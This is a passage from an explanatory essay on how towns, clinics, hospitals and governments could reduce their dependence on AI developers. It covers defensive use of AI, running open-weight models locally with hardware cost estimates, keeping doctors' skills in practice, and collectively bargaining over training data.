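*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they did not cause lasting skill loss. But people still had plenty of other mental work to practise on, which superintelligence might not leave them.

### Protection from other people's AI

A town that gave up AI would still have bank accounts and water pumps that someone else's AI could attack. Cotra compares needing AI for defense to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws fast enough. She expects auditors may need it to detect fraud, and people may need it to filter out highly persuasive propaganda.

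The town could get some of this protection without an AI of its own. Once a developer publishes a fix for a software flaw, anyone can install it, and the town could go back to opening its water valves by hand. Neither would help much against a swarm of intelligent drones, so the town would need a government with comparable weapons and would depend indirectly on whoever supplied that government's AI.

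Cotra suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check that the companies complied. People would still need the supplier, but the supplier would find it harder to turn its AI against them.

### Keeping a copy of the AI

People could also avoid depending on a supplier by running AI themselves. A clinic that downloads an open-weight model good at diagnosing pneumonia can still use it for that in twenty years, even if the best models are vastly better by then. The same model would be much less useful for trading shares or defending a network, because its user would be competing against people with newer AI. The lag of open-weight models behind the best ones therefore matters less for basic needs than for competition.

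The largest models are expensive to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each. If a chip with 200 gigabytes of memory costs $40,000, a clinic would need at least seven of them, for $280,000, and would also have to pay for electricity and someone to look after the machines. A hospital could afford this, and a group of small clinics could share the cost. They would still need a chip supplier to replace chips that failed, even if they no longer needed an AI developer.

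Governments could buy the machines instead and let schools, hospitals and small firms use them. Running published models would cost far less than training new ones to match the best. If a leading developer's training run costs $1 billion this year and costs keep rising by a factor of 3.5 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a public rival would have to spend $3.5 billion next year and about $12 billion the year after. Few countries could afford that alone, so most would have to share a model or settle for an older one.

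Restrepo's idea of distributing the income from compute would give people money, but it wouldn't necessarily let them use the compute themselves. If the government also let them use it, they would have an alternative to the developers but would depend more on the government.

### Keeping people in practice

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them do one colonoscopy in ten without AI. Going by the Norwegian figures, less experienced doctors would then find polyps in about eight fewer patients per thousand. Experienced doctors would find as many as before, because the AI didn't help them.

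The better AI becomes, the more it would harm patients to have doctors treat them without it just to keep up their skills. If AI became vastly superior, hospitals could hardly justify this, and doctors would have to train on simulators or recordings of old cases with known outcomes. That would be cheaper and safer, but it might not prepare them as well for a real emergency.

If AI became unavailable, doctors' knowledge would help patients as much as it does today. Human skills, like downloaded models, could therefore serve as a fallback even if the suppliers' AI were far more capable. But someone would have to keep paying for training that would seem pointless in every year the AI worked.

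### Bargaining over information

The other options make people less dependent on developers. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) instead propose that people bargain collectively with developers, who also need them. Developers train on information that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users produce. These producers would pool their rights to it and appoint trusted organisations to negotiate payment, limits on its use, and reports on how developers use it.

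Sellers can get a much higher price by bargaining together. Suppose the patient records of a thousand hospitals are worth $100 million to a developer, and the records of any 999 of them are worth $99.99 million. A hospital that negotiates alone can charge at most $10,000, because that is all the developer loses without its records. If all thousand refuse to sell separately, they can charge up to $100 million, or $100,000 each.

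The main obstacle is legal. Competition authorities may treat an agreement between sellers as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to state that such groups are lawful. The groups would also need to track who contributed what and estimate how much it improved a model. They would have to stop developers from getting the same information elsewhere, since one hospital that sold cheaply could weaken the rest.

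Developers can often train on whatever is public, so researchers who wanted to bargain with them might have to publish less, which would also give everyone else less access to their work. Vincent and colleagues argue that open information now gives the most power to those with the most capital to exploit it. They suggest that groups could still share information freely with everyone except the market leaders. They also doubt that open models are enough to spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit from the open ones.

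It isn't clear how long developers will need people's information. Information is hard to remove from a model already trained on it, and in mathematics AI can practise on problems and check its own answers. A superintelligence would probably still need to find out what people want, how patients feel and what happened in a town yesterday. But developers could learn much of this from their customers, who provide it in return for the service.

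The hospitals would therefore be in a much stronger bargaining position before such an AI exists than after. They could also ask for something that lasts longer than a yearly fee, such as shares in the developer or the right to keep and run a copy of the model they helped train.
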